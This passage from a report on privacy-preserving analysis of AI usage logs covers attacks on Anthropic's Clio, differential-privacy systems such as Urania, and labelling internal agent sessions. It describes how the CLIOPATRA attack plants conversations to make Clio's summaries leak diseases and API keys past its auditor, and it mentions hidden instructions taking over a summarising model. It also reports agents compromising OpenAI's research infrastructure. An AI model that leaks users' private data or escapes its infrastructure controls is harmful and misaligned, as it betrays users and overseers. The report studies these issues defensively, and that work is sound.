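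Another test used programming conversations, which are closer to what an AI company's logs contain. Each of the 100 targeted conversations asked for an app and included an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The attacker extracted the key from 56% of them. But every request told the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to appear in the summary. Most programmers wouldn't include that instruction, although many do paste keys into conversations.

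### What the automated auditor missed

For most experiments, the researchers switched off Clio's auditor and tested it separately. Across the four model families, the cautious attack had extracted a disease from 163 topic clusters. The auditor should have removed these clusters, but it gave none of them a score of 1 or 2 and gave 58% a 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit all the clusters made no difference.

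According to the auditor's explanations, the descriptions contained no names or places, age and gender are common facts, and the diseases were generic. That is a fair reading by the standards in its instructions, since many 47-year-old men have had lung cancer. But the attacker already knows who the target is and needs only the diagnosis, so a description without a name can be enough.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's promised protection extends to ages and diseases. Its prompts list names, locations and contact details, but they add "and so on", and the Clio paper claims much broader protection. A privacy document Anthropic published in August 2026 more or less settles the matter in their favour. It lists learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person as a harm, and its example is inferring that someone has a serious medical condition.

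### The 2026 pilot for outside researchers

Anthropic introduced Clio mainly as a tool for its own analysts. In 2026, a pilot gave teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR access to Clio's results, and in August Anthropic published the topic clusters those teams had received.

The researchers never ran Clio themselves or saw a conversation. Each team submitted its questions and settings, and Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them before the company ran the study on its own servers. The conversations took place in April and May 2026 and came from people on individual plans, not business or API customers. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the company used data only from people who had agreed to let it train models on their data.

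After the four automated layers, Anthropic's staff read every topic cluster before releasing it. They removed or edited 1.9% of Stanford's topic clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. Oxford's figure excludes the facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely. Staff made these changes because of privacy problems, poor-quality results or descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the automated layers let something private through.

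The agreements let Anthropic raise concerns about what the teams wrote only if they involved user privacy, its own confidential information, material that would help people break its rules, or accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found. A company that let outsiders study its compute use would need similar terms, because a breakdown it could veto would have little value.

### The Imperial College audit

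Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in attacking systems to find their weaknesses, to try to identify people from the data. It gave the lab two weeks, the topic clusters, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do.

Anthropic's threat model assumes a "motivated intruder", a standard it took from the UK's data protection regulator. The intruder is competent, has the best AI models available, can use anything a member of the public could find, and knows how Clio works, including close versions of its prompts. The intruder succeeds by doing any of the following:

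- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group;
- linking an organisation to something it hasn't made public, such as a planned product.

The intruder can threaten someone's privacy without narrowing the search to one person. Narrowing it to twenty candidates might be acceptable if the conversation is about swimming, but Anthropic would be much more concerned if it were about leaving a partner.

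The Imperial team didn't identify any users or find a violation of the threat model. They linked one topic cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link doesn't identify any of them. It thinks a private tool is unlikely to be revealed this way, because the study excluded business customers and a tool would need many unrelated users to appear at all.

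That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company's own logs, where nearly everyone might use the same private tools and the tools' names could reveal what the company is building. Anthropic plans to respond to the finding anyway by substantially raising the minimum number of users per topic cluster, changing how Claude writes descriptions so that fewer distinctive phrases survive, and trying the Imperial team's linking method itself before future releases.

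A capable team's two weeks of failed attempts are good evidence that the release is hard to exploit by reading it. They can't rule out a better method, or an intruder who knows more about one of the users. Still, grouping conversations seems to help a great deal compared with releasing individual transcripts. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) re-identified participants from individual interviews in another Anthropic dataset.

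### Would anyone plant conversations?

The audit did not test CLIOPATRA's attack, because the Imperial team received finished topic clusters and could no longer plant anything among the conversations. Anthropic considered planting in its threat model but regards it as impractical, so it assumes an attacker works only from published data.

Anthropic concludes that the attack is possible but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so the attacker has to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers will ask. The planted conversations must then be picked in random sampling from a very large amount of traffic, group together closely enough to meet the minimum sizes, and get past the auditor and the human reviewers.

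Annamalai and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, reply that the audit didn't test this attack and that sharing the results with more people gives attackers more reason to try it. Both points are fair. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme, and published descriptions are more useful to an attacker than internal ones.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best argument. Suppose a study uses one conversation in 1,000. An attacker can make up for that by planting more conversations, but the target's own conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. Even someone who discussed their illness in 20 separate conversations would have only about a 2% chance of appearing. CLIOPATRA's success rates mostly don't account for sampling, so the chance of success against a particular person would be far lower than 2%. An attacker with a long list of targets would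 have better odds of catching someone, but Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested attacks on several people at once. A company that classified all of its logs would lose this protection.

The argument about human reviewers is weaker. Annamalai and colleagues tested a disguised version of the attack, in which only about 15% of the successful descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms. With Claude models, it extracted almost as many diseases as the undisguised version. They didn't measure whether real reviewers would have become suspicious, but a reviewer looking for personal details has no reason to remove a description that doesn't seem to contain any.

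Creating large numbers of accounts is also feasible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90–99%. The people running the campaigns stand to gain a competitive AI model, though, which is worth far more than one stranger's diagnosis. A journalist's source or a politician's health might justify more effort, so it is hard to judge whether the effort is "out of proportion to the reward" without knowing who the target is.

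Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, commented on the attack in March 2026, before the pilot's results came out. In *Research highlight*, he described CLIOPATRA as a clever new version of an old attack, since researchers have known for decades that fake records can defeat k-anonymity. He mainly argued that people should ignore "privacy-preserving" systems whose designers don't say which attackers they should withstand, as cryptographers do with new protocols. In a footnote, he suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic took samples, probably had reasonable internal controls and wasn't sharing the data publicly.

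Anthropic has since published a threat model, which meets part of that demand. It has also published the data, so one of Desfontaines's three reasons for leniency no longer applies to the pilot.

### Fixed categories leak less

Much of what CLIOPATRA extracts depends on free text, which a compute breakdown doesn't need. Annamalai and colleagues discuss OpenAI's system for studying how people use ChatGPT, which assigns conversations labels from fixed lists and publishes only results that combine 100 users. They accept that this gives an attacker less to exploit, because a label from a fixed list can't contain an API key. They still expect problems, since the lists have up to 333 labels each, a rare label can single out a conversation, and fake accounts could count towards the 100 users. They haven't tried the attack on OpenAI's system.

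Metric 12's seven categories are much coarser than 333 labels, and a company-wide total for each would reveal very little about anyone. Splitting the totals by team or by week brings back the privacy risk because the groups become small. Hiding the smallest numbers doesn't always help. Anthropic gives the example of a topic cluster of 100 conversations, in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Clio withholds the figure for high frustration because it is too small, but readers can work out from the other two that it is 1%.

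## Usage statistics with provable privacy guarantees

Readers could easily work out Clio's withheld 1% by subtraction because the other two figures were exact. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every figure, and its mathematical guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows. Google has built two systems that use it to study how people use AI. The method works well for counting common things in large collections, but badly for adding up GPU-hours.

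### What the proof covers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by a single record, such as Mira's conversation. A program M that turns data into published results satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if this holds for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

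Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The probabilities come from the program's own random noise, and e is about 2.72. Including Mira's conversation can't make any result much more or less likely. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, a result that has a 10% chance without her conversation has at most a 27% chance with it. The δ term allows for rare failures, and designers usually make it tiny.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the data includes Mira's conversation. If δ is 0, the published results can raise that estimate to at most 51% when ε is 0.04, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.3% when ε is 5. When ε is 14, the factor e^ε is over a million, so the proof rules out almost nothing, although the noise may still stop real attacks.

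The privacy guarantee limits only what readers can learn from Mira's own record. If the results show that nearly everyone at Larkfield debugs tests with Claude, readers can guess that Mira does too, even if her record isn't in the data.

### Noise, budgets and the protected unit

For counts, the usual noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. If one record can add up to k to the counts in total, the noise z has these properties:

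Pr[z] is proportional to e^(−ε|z|/k)

standard deviation ≈ √2 × k/ε

Suppose one user can add up to 5 to a count, ε is 1, and the count is 50 with that user and 45 without. A published figure of 52 requires noise of 2 in the first case and 7 in the second. Noise of 7 is less likely than noise of 2 by a factor of e^((7−2)/5), or e, which is the maximum ratio for ε = 1.

The noise here has a standard deviation of about 7, regardless of the size of the count. That standard deviation is 14% of a count of 50 but only 0.14% of a count of 5,000.

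| True count | Noise as a share of the count, ε = 1 | Noise as a share of the count, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 141% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

Publishing more results about the same records weakens the protection. If a company published the same count every day with fresh noise, readers could average the figures and remove most of the noise. The ε values of separate releases therefore add up, which is why people call ε a privacy budget. For example, two releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2. The ε values for counts of non-overlapping groups don't add up, because each record affects only one count. Further processing of a published result doesn't increase ε, because it doesn't use the original data again.

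A company also has to decide whether the "record" is one conversation or everything from one user. Suppose it publishes a weekly breakdown with ε = 1 per conversation. Each conversation falls in a single week, so its ε stays at 1 all year. But an employee who had one conversation every week would have a total ε of 52 for the year, and one who had several a week would have a higher ε and therefore less protection.

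Protecting all of a user's records together requires a cap on how much each person can contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) applies such a cap in DP-SPIN, a system that counts topics from a list fixed in advance. If a user's contributions add up to more than the cap, DP-SPIN scales them all down by the same factor. With a cap of 20, someone with 30 coding sessions and 10 evaluation sessions would count as 15 and 5. The scaling preserves that person's mix of uses but undercounts their sessions.

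### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe Google's attempt to produce topic clusters like Clio's with a proof of privacy. Urania first needs a list of about 200 keywords. It can take them from a public dataset, which costs no privacy budget, or from the private conversations. In the second case, it keeps only words whose noisy count passes a threshold, so a word from a single conversation is very unlikely to survive. The system then works in six steps:

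1. A language model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and the same embedding model that Clio used turns the summary into numbers.
2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the topic clusters. An ordinary centre is the exact average of its members, so someone who knew all but one of them could calculate the last. The private version adds noise and outputs only the centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
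3. Urania adds noise to the size of each topic cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum.
4. It samples conversations from each remaining topic cluster. For each one, a language model picks at most five keywords from the list.
5. Urania counts how often each keyword came up in the topic cluster, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the top few keywords.
6. A language model writes a name and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

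Mira's conversation might add one to the counts for each of "Python", "debugging" and "testing". If the list came from public data, "Larkfield" almost certainly wouldn't be on it, so it couldn't be one of her keywords.

The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the centres, the sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list, if that list came from private data. Noise can also raise the measured size of an empty topic cluster above the minimum. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, presumably because leaving them blank would reveal that the cluster was empty.

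The proof doesn't require the language model to follow its instructions. In steps 1 and 4, the model handles each conversation separately, so Mira's conversation can affect only its own embedding and five keywords. Even if instructions hidden in a conversation took over the model, that conversation could add at most 5 to the keyword counts, and the noise is large enough to mask that. This limit requires ordinary code to discard any keywords after the fifth and any words that aren't on the list. In step 6, the model receives only results that are already private. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends on Claude following its instructions.

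The proof also holds if an attacker plants conversations, because it doesn't depend on what the other records contain. Annamalai and colleagues ran their CLIOPATRA attacks on Urania too, and Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, highlighted that it resisted them much better than Clio did, even at an ε of around 25.

A description can meet the privacy guarantee and still be inaccurate, because the model writing it could misread the keywords or invent a trend. DP-SPIN uses a program to check the numbers, comparisons and rankings in the text against the published figures. This can catch an invented ranking, but not a conversation that the classifier put under the wrong topic.

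### How much detail Urania loses

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version to compare with Urania. It keeps Clio's summaries, k-means grouping and descriptions, but omits the privacy auditor and uses only one facet. They ran both systems on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Each total in this table is the sum of the ε values for the centres, sizes, keyword counts and keyword list. The second column shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The last column shows how often a language model judge preferred Urania's summary of a conversation.

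| Total ε | Topics found | Average similarity to the nearest Clio summary | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 0.750 | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 0.749 | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.748 | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.774 | 64% |
| No noise | 91% | 0.759 | not reported |

Urania lost most of its topics well before ε reached a strict value. The number of topic clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private k-means, which found fewer centres and put some of them too far from any conversations. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappeared almost entirely.

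The other two measures overstate how well Urania performed. The similarity score compares each Urania summary with the closest one from the simplified Clio, so topics that Urania misses don't lower it, and it was highest at the strictest privacy setting. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that the judge preferred Urania's summaries because frequent keywords made them more concise and focused. But both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored the summaries separately, so it was mostly choosing between two poor summaries.

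Individual examples show what Urania's descriptions missed. One user asked how to use Bash to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal. The simplified Clio put this under scripting and command-line automation, while Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Another user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania described this as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the keyword list did not include "Russian".

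Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tested how well such results answer factual questions about a dataset. On WildChat, with ε between 1 and 10, an agent that saw only Urania's output answered 6–7% of the questions correctly. It answered 35–39% correctly using counts over a fixed list of categories, and 53–63% using the output of SHIP, the paper's own system. SHIP works out which attributes the questions depend on, builds levels of categories for each one, and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data.

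Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for questions of this kind, whereas Urania is for exploring a collection without knowing what to ask. They also acknowledge that the way they prepared the correct answers may favour SHIP. Still, the result is encouraging for a compute breakdown, because its categories are known in advance. A company could skip the private k-means step, the main cause of Urania's lost topics, and use its whole privacy budget for the counts.

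### Tests and real use

Liu and colleagues also tested Urania's privacy, at ε = 21. They made a set of 100 conversations, including one sensitive one about health, and ran Urania and the simplified Clio 200 times each, leaving out the health conversation in half the runs. A simple detector then used the summaries to predict whether that conversation had been included. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

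This is very weak evidence for the significantly stronger protection that Knop and Liu claim. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The detector also barely worked on the system with no formal protection. At ε = 21 the proof adds little, because e^21 is about 1.3 billion. The CLIOPATRA attacks are a much better test, since they worked against Clio.

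Google has since used Urania on real traffic at a far stricter privacy setting. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 topic clusters and measured 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04, with one conversation as the protected unit. For someone with 100 conversations, ε would therefore be at most 4.

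Random sampling can make such a small ε possible. If each conversation enters the study with probability q, and nobody outside knows which ones did, a guarantee of ε for the sample becomes:

ε for all conversations = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

Sampling one conversation in 50, for example, reduces ε from 1 to about 0.034. This formalizes Anthropic's argument that sampling protects most users. A company with millions of conversations can discard most of them and still have enough to count, but one with a few thousand internal sessions a week may not.

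Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not read the conversations to check the labels, so they treat their results as showing directions and rankings, not precise amounts.

### Google's provably private insights

Urania protects people from readers of the published results, but the company running it still holds the conversations, and its staff might be able to read them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a system that restricts Google as well. It runs inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer's processor and memory. According to Tandon's slides for a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, these environments are supposed to prevent the machine's operator from seeing a program's data or altering the program, and to give other computers cryptographic proof of which program is running.

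Google uses the system in Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. It covers some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The process has five steps:

1. The phone checks that Google's key service is running published code inside a trusted execution environment.
2. The phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
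3. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs on that list, after checking that they are also running in trusted execution environments.
4. Inside one of these, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, sorts the transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
5. Another program caps each upload's contribution, adds up the categories and adds noise. Google receives only the noisy counts.

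Google has published the code and records approved versions in a public log. An outsider can build the program from the code and check that its digital fingerprint matches the one in the log. The access policy also limits how many times the system can use an upload, so an analyst can't repeat a query until the noise averages out.

Analysts can change the question they ask the language model at any time, because the privacy guarantee comes from the counting step. In Tandon's example, the model sorts a voice note full of names and phone numbers into a common category, "reminder". The system releases the count for that category but withholds the count for a rare one, "alien encounter".

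Lagzdin and Ramage published a breakdown of Recorder topics with ε = 1 per user. That is much stricter than any setting in Urania's original tests, but the system protects one upload at a time, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). To protect everything a user does in a week, the analyst has to schedule one upload per phone per week. Cheu and colleagues planned to remove this restriction by grouping uploads by user inside the protected environment.

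Scale is a harder problem for anyone applying this to agent logs. Tandon reports that Google's production system ran only on CPUs, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs, and that speed and memory limits made models above 20 billion parameters hard to use. An agent session can run to 100,000 tokens, much longer than a voice note. Google plans to use GPUs and its own AI chips, which can also run protected workloads.

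### Secure aggregation and what people must still trust

Trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, a program's timing or its pattern of memory use. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new ones. In May 2026 they announced a second layer of protection, called secure aggregation, which lets a server learn a total without decrypting the individual numbers.

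In a simplified version, three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1, and add the secret random numbers 40, 17 and 22. The server receives 41, 17 and 23, which add up to 81. A small committee of other phones helps it subtract the total of the secret numbers, 79, but not any single one, so the server can compute only the sum of the values, 2. In Google's version, the total that the committee helps recover already includes noise, and no single phone holds the whole key.

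This version needs only a single message from each phone that submits data, while earlier versions needed phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. Google is using it to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone. In principle, the same method could add up totals from several companies.

Secure aggregation can't replace the protected language model in Recorder, because the server can add encrypted numbers but can't read an encrypted transcript. The phone, or a company's own machine, would have to classify the text first and submit only the category.

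Even with both layers, people have to trust several things:

- The hardware maker must have built the chip properly and must not be helping the service provider. With secure aggregation, a broken chip no longer exposes individual values by itself.
- The software on the phone must carry out the checks before it uploads anything.
- Somebody outside Google has to read the published code and watch the log. Publishing code doesn't help if nobody inspects it.
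- Too many of the committee's phones must not be working together with the server.

Cheu and colleagues also say that outsiders can't verify that the system deletes data on time.

An AI company that already stores its staff's agent logs in readable form would gain less from these guarantees. It could use trusted execution environments to show employees that one analysis produced only noisy counts, but it couldn't use them to show that nobody had read the original logs.

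### Why sessions are easier to count than GPU-hours

No published test seems to have applied these methods to totals of compute use, so this argument is an inference from the formulas. Cheu and colleagues explain that without a limit on how much one record can contribute, no finite amount of noise can hide its contribution. A session adds one to a count, but a job's compute use has no natural maximum, so the company has to choose a cap and record every larger job as if it had used only that much.

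Suppose a company ran one pre-training job of 2 million GPU-hours and 10,000 smaller jobs of 100 GPU-hours each. Pre-training really took 67% of the total. With ε = 1 and each job as the protected unit, the company could choose any of these caps:

| Cap per job, in GPU-hours | Standard deviation of the noise | Pre-training after the cap | Pre-training's share before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2,800,000 | 2,000,000 | 67% |
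| 100,000 | 141,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The lowest cap gives an accurate total for the small jobs but removes nearly all of the pre-training. The highest cap keeps the pre-training but adds too much noise to measure it. No cap in between works either, because the giant job counts only up to the cap and the noise is always about 1.4 times the cap. Differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one job existed, but the main purpose of the breakdown is to show this job.

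Choosing the cap automatically wouldn't help. When no cap is specified, Google's system sets one at about the 83rd percentile of contributions, which is sensible when most users contribute similar amounts. On Kalos, more than nine in ten jobs were small evaluations, so a cap at the 83rd percentile would be no bigger than one of the larger evaluation jobs, and almost all the pre-training compute would go uncounted.

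Splitting the giant job into daily pieces would not solve the problem, because each piece would have its own guarantee and the ε values would add up over the whole run. It makes more sense to take GPU-hours from the scheduler without adding noise and restrict who can see them, since the size of a training run is a commercial secret, not personal information.

Counts of sessions suit the method much better. If 2,000 staff can each contribute up to 20 sessions a week and ε is 1 per person per week, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 sessions. That is 0.7% of the count for a category with 4,000 sessions, but 141% of the count for a ten-person team with 20 sessions in a category. The company could therefore publish company-wide figures but not figures for small teams.

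The cap can still distort the result when people use agents very unevenly. If an engineer's script starts 5,000 agent sessions in a week, only 20 would count, even though that engineer may be the company's clearest example of automated research. Raising the cap to 5,000 would increase the noise to about 7,000, which is more than the category's total of 4,000. A company could instead apply the cap only to sessions that people start themselves, and count scripted sessions separately without noise if their logs contain nothing personal.

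## Classifying a company's internal agent logs

Session counts are only as accurate as the session labels, and agent sessions are harder to label than the chats in Clio's published tests. AI companies have nonetheless begun to publish breakdowns of how their own staff use agents. These breakdowns count sessions, requests or tokens, so they are poor measures of compute use, because an agent can start a job that uses hundreds of times as much compute as the agent itself.

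### What an agent log contains

A chat log consists mostly of one person's messages and the model's replies. Tool calls and their results make up much more of an agent log, since a single result may be a thousand lines of error messages or an entire program. The log usually also includes the time of each step, the model's name and the number of tokens.

People write very little of the text in agent logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by outside users. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. The user's purpose may therefore appear in one sentence near the top of the log, followed by 100,000 tokens of code.

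A classifier could mislabel such a session as evaluation just because the agent opened a folder called "evals". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, reduced this risk by labelling each request by the outcome the user asked for, regardless of which tools the agent used.

Some sessions are too long for a classifier to read at once. METR (2026) faced this problem with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. One model summarised what the agent did between human messages, keeping changes to the code in full, and a second model judged the shortened transcript. A summary can easily omit the command that launched a training job, so a company should first use an ordinary program to extract job submissions from the tool calls.

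An agent can also divide its work among sub-agents, which often have separate logs. A sub-agent's log may contain only an instruction to search 40 files for a function name, so it makes more sense to label the parent session and give its sub-agents the same label.

The parent agent's order may also appear in the log where a person's message would normally be. METR warns that when staff use one agent to start others, these orders can look just like human messages. Confusing the two would be among the most serious mistakes for a facet about who directs the work. METR checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or higher if the person checking couldn't tell the difference either.

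Agents that start on a schedule often run under a shared service account, such as "research-bot", so the log contains no person's name. Clio's minimum sizes depend partly on the number of accounts, so it might drop a thousand sessions from one service account, even if they are the most automated research in the company. Published studies also tend to omit this work. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues left scripted runs out of their figures for how long agents work.

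Finally, some agents have access to the computing cluster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and in about two hours found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. The agent log of a session like this contains the commands, but only the scheduler's records show how much compute the jobs used.

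### Facets for research work

Nearly all internal sessions fall into one category of Metric 12, internal inference, so the facets have to divide that category further. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a useful starting point. O\*NET is a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, but its tasks for computer researchers are vague, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks specific to AI research, in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It suggests using the list to classify companies' internal usage logs, much as Clio classifies conversations.

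Here is an illustrative set of facets, with answers for an invented session. Mira, the researcher at Larkfield, asks an agent to find out why the company's newest model refuses harmless chemistry questions. The agent and two sub-agents read a sample of the training data and trace the refusals to one batch of example answers. The agent suggests retraining a small model without that batch. Mira replies "go ahead", and the agent submits a job that holds 8 GPUs for ten hours.

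| Facet | Possible answers | Mira's session |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of research | Epoch AI's six phases, not AI research, unclear | Analyse |
| Task | One sentence in the classifier's own words | Find out why a model refuses harmless chemistry questions |
| Who chose the problem? | Person, agent, automatic schedule, unclear | Person |
| Who chose the method? | Person, agent, agent with a person's approval, unclear | Agent with a person's approval |
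| Safety or capabilities work | Safety, capabilities, both, neither, unclear | Both |

The first answer is debatable, because the agent also designed, built and ran an experiment. Labelling each prompt separately would preserve that detail. The stage also doesn't determine the retraining job's Metric 12 category. Epoch AI decided against organising its list by pre-training, post-training and inference, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under several headings. A company therefore needs a facet for the work in the session and a separate tag for the job, which here would be "experimentation".

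The two questions about direction are based on Anthropic's study of outside users. Its classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

A single question about who set the direction would be hard to answer consistently as agents take on longer projects. In one project Anthropic describes, agents spent 800 cumulative hours studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. One classifier might reasonably credit the people with the direction, and another might reasonably credit the agents. Approval is also ambiguous, because Mira's "go ahead" looks the same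 in the log whether she studied the plan for an hour or didn't read it.

The last facet is there because Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is automating safety research faster or slower than capabilities research. Many sessions serve both kinds of research. For example, Mira's experiment could make the model more useful and also show how its safety training works.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI restricted training while it strengthened its controls. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of its reinforcement learning runs on Astra-class models, measured by GPU allocation, were for testing safety and security improvements. A classifier given only the operation, reinforcement learning on a highly capable model, would probably have labeled these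 runs as capabilities work.

The company also has an incentive to label sessions generously, since a large safety share looks good. One way to limit this is to count a session as safety work only if it would have been pointless without a safety question. Under that rule, Mira's session would move from "both" to "capabilities", because Larkfield would want a more useful model anyway.

### What companies have published

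Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and ran its privacy-preserving analysis tool on 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The classifier could label a transcript with more than one coding task.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |
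| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input, on average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Because of how Anthropic drew its sample, the percentages show how the mix of work changed, but not whether the amount of any kind of work increased. The changes are consistent with teams delegating more to Claude, although Anthropic notes that teams may instead have adopted the tool for different work.

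For August, it also assigned each transcript one main task and compared teams. Building new features made up 54.6% of the pre-training team's use, and much of that was running extra experiments. Understanding code made up 48.9% of the security team's use. These categories describe programming tasks, so "new features" could cover an experiment on one team and a customer product on another. A company that wanted to know how much of its agent use went to research would need different categories.

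Johnston and colleagues labelled Codex requests with ten broad task categories, divided into about forty narrower ones. The broad category "Research" covers looking things up, for instance on the web or in internal documents. Work on an AI experiment would mostly fall under coding, engineering operations or data analysis, so the "Research" share doesn't measure AI research.

Their figures do show why a company has to classify agent logs as well as chats. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. Categories designed for chats may not work well for agent logs. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classified nearly half of all prompts as "asking", a larger share than "doing". Codex users mostly give the agent work to carry out, so a facet with only those two options would put most agent sessions under "doing".

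In September 2026, OpenAI came closest to a breakdown of research use when it applied Epoch AI's taxonomy to its researchers' coding-agent tokens. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour.

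High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output tokens. That is weak evidence that people still do nearly all the planning, because a plan takes few tokens to write. An agent might use 50 tokens to decide to run one experiment and drop another, and commit thousands of GPU-hours by doing so.

Use was also very uneven. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A tool's share of the average person's use can therefore differ greatly from its share of total use. Johnston and colleagues found that, among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. A compute breakdown needs the share of the total, since a few heavy users can account for most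 of the compute.

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures cover results more than use. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is strong evidence of heavy internal use, but there is no way to convert a share of code into a share of compute.

### Checking the labels

The checks companies have published mostly test something easier than identifying a session's purpose. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to assign each Codex user a persona, such as developer or general knowledge worker, and compared the results with job titles for a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier labeled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

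Each person's persona was the most common label among their requests over 30 days, and using the most common label hides many errors on individual requests. Suppose there are only two labels and the classifier gets each request right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Over 31 requests, the majority label would be right about 99% of the time. The test could therefore go well even if 30% of the single-request labels were wrong.

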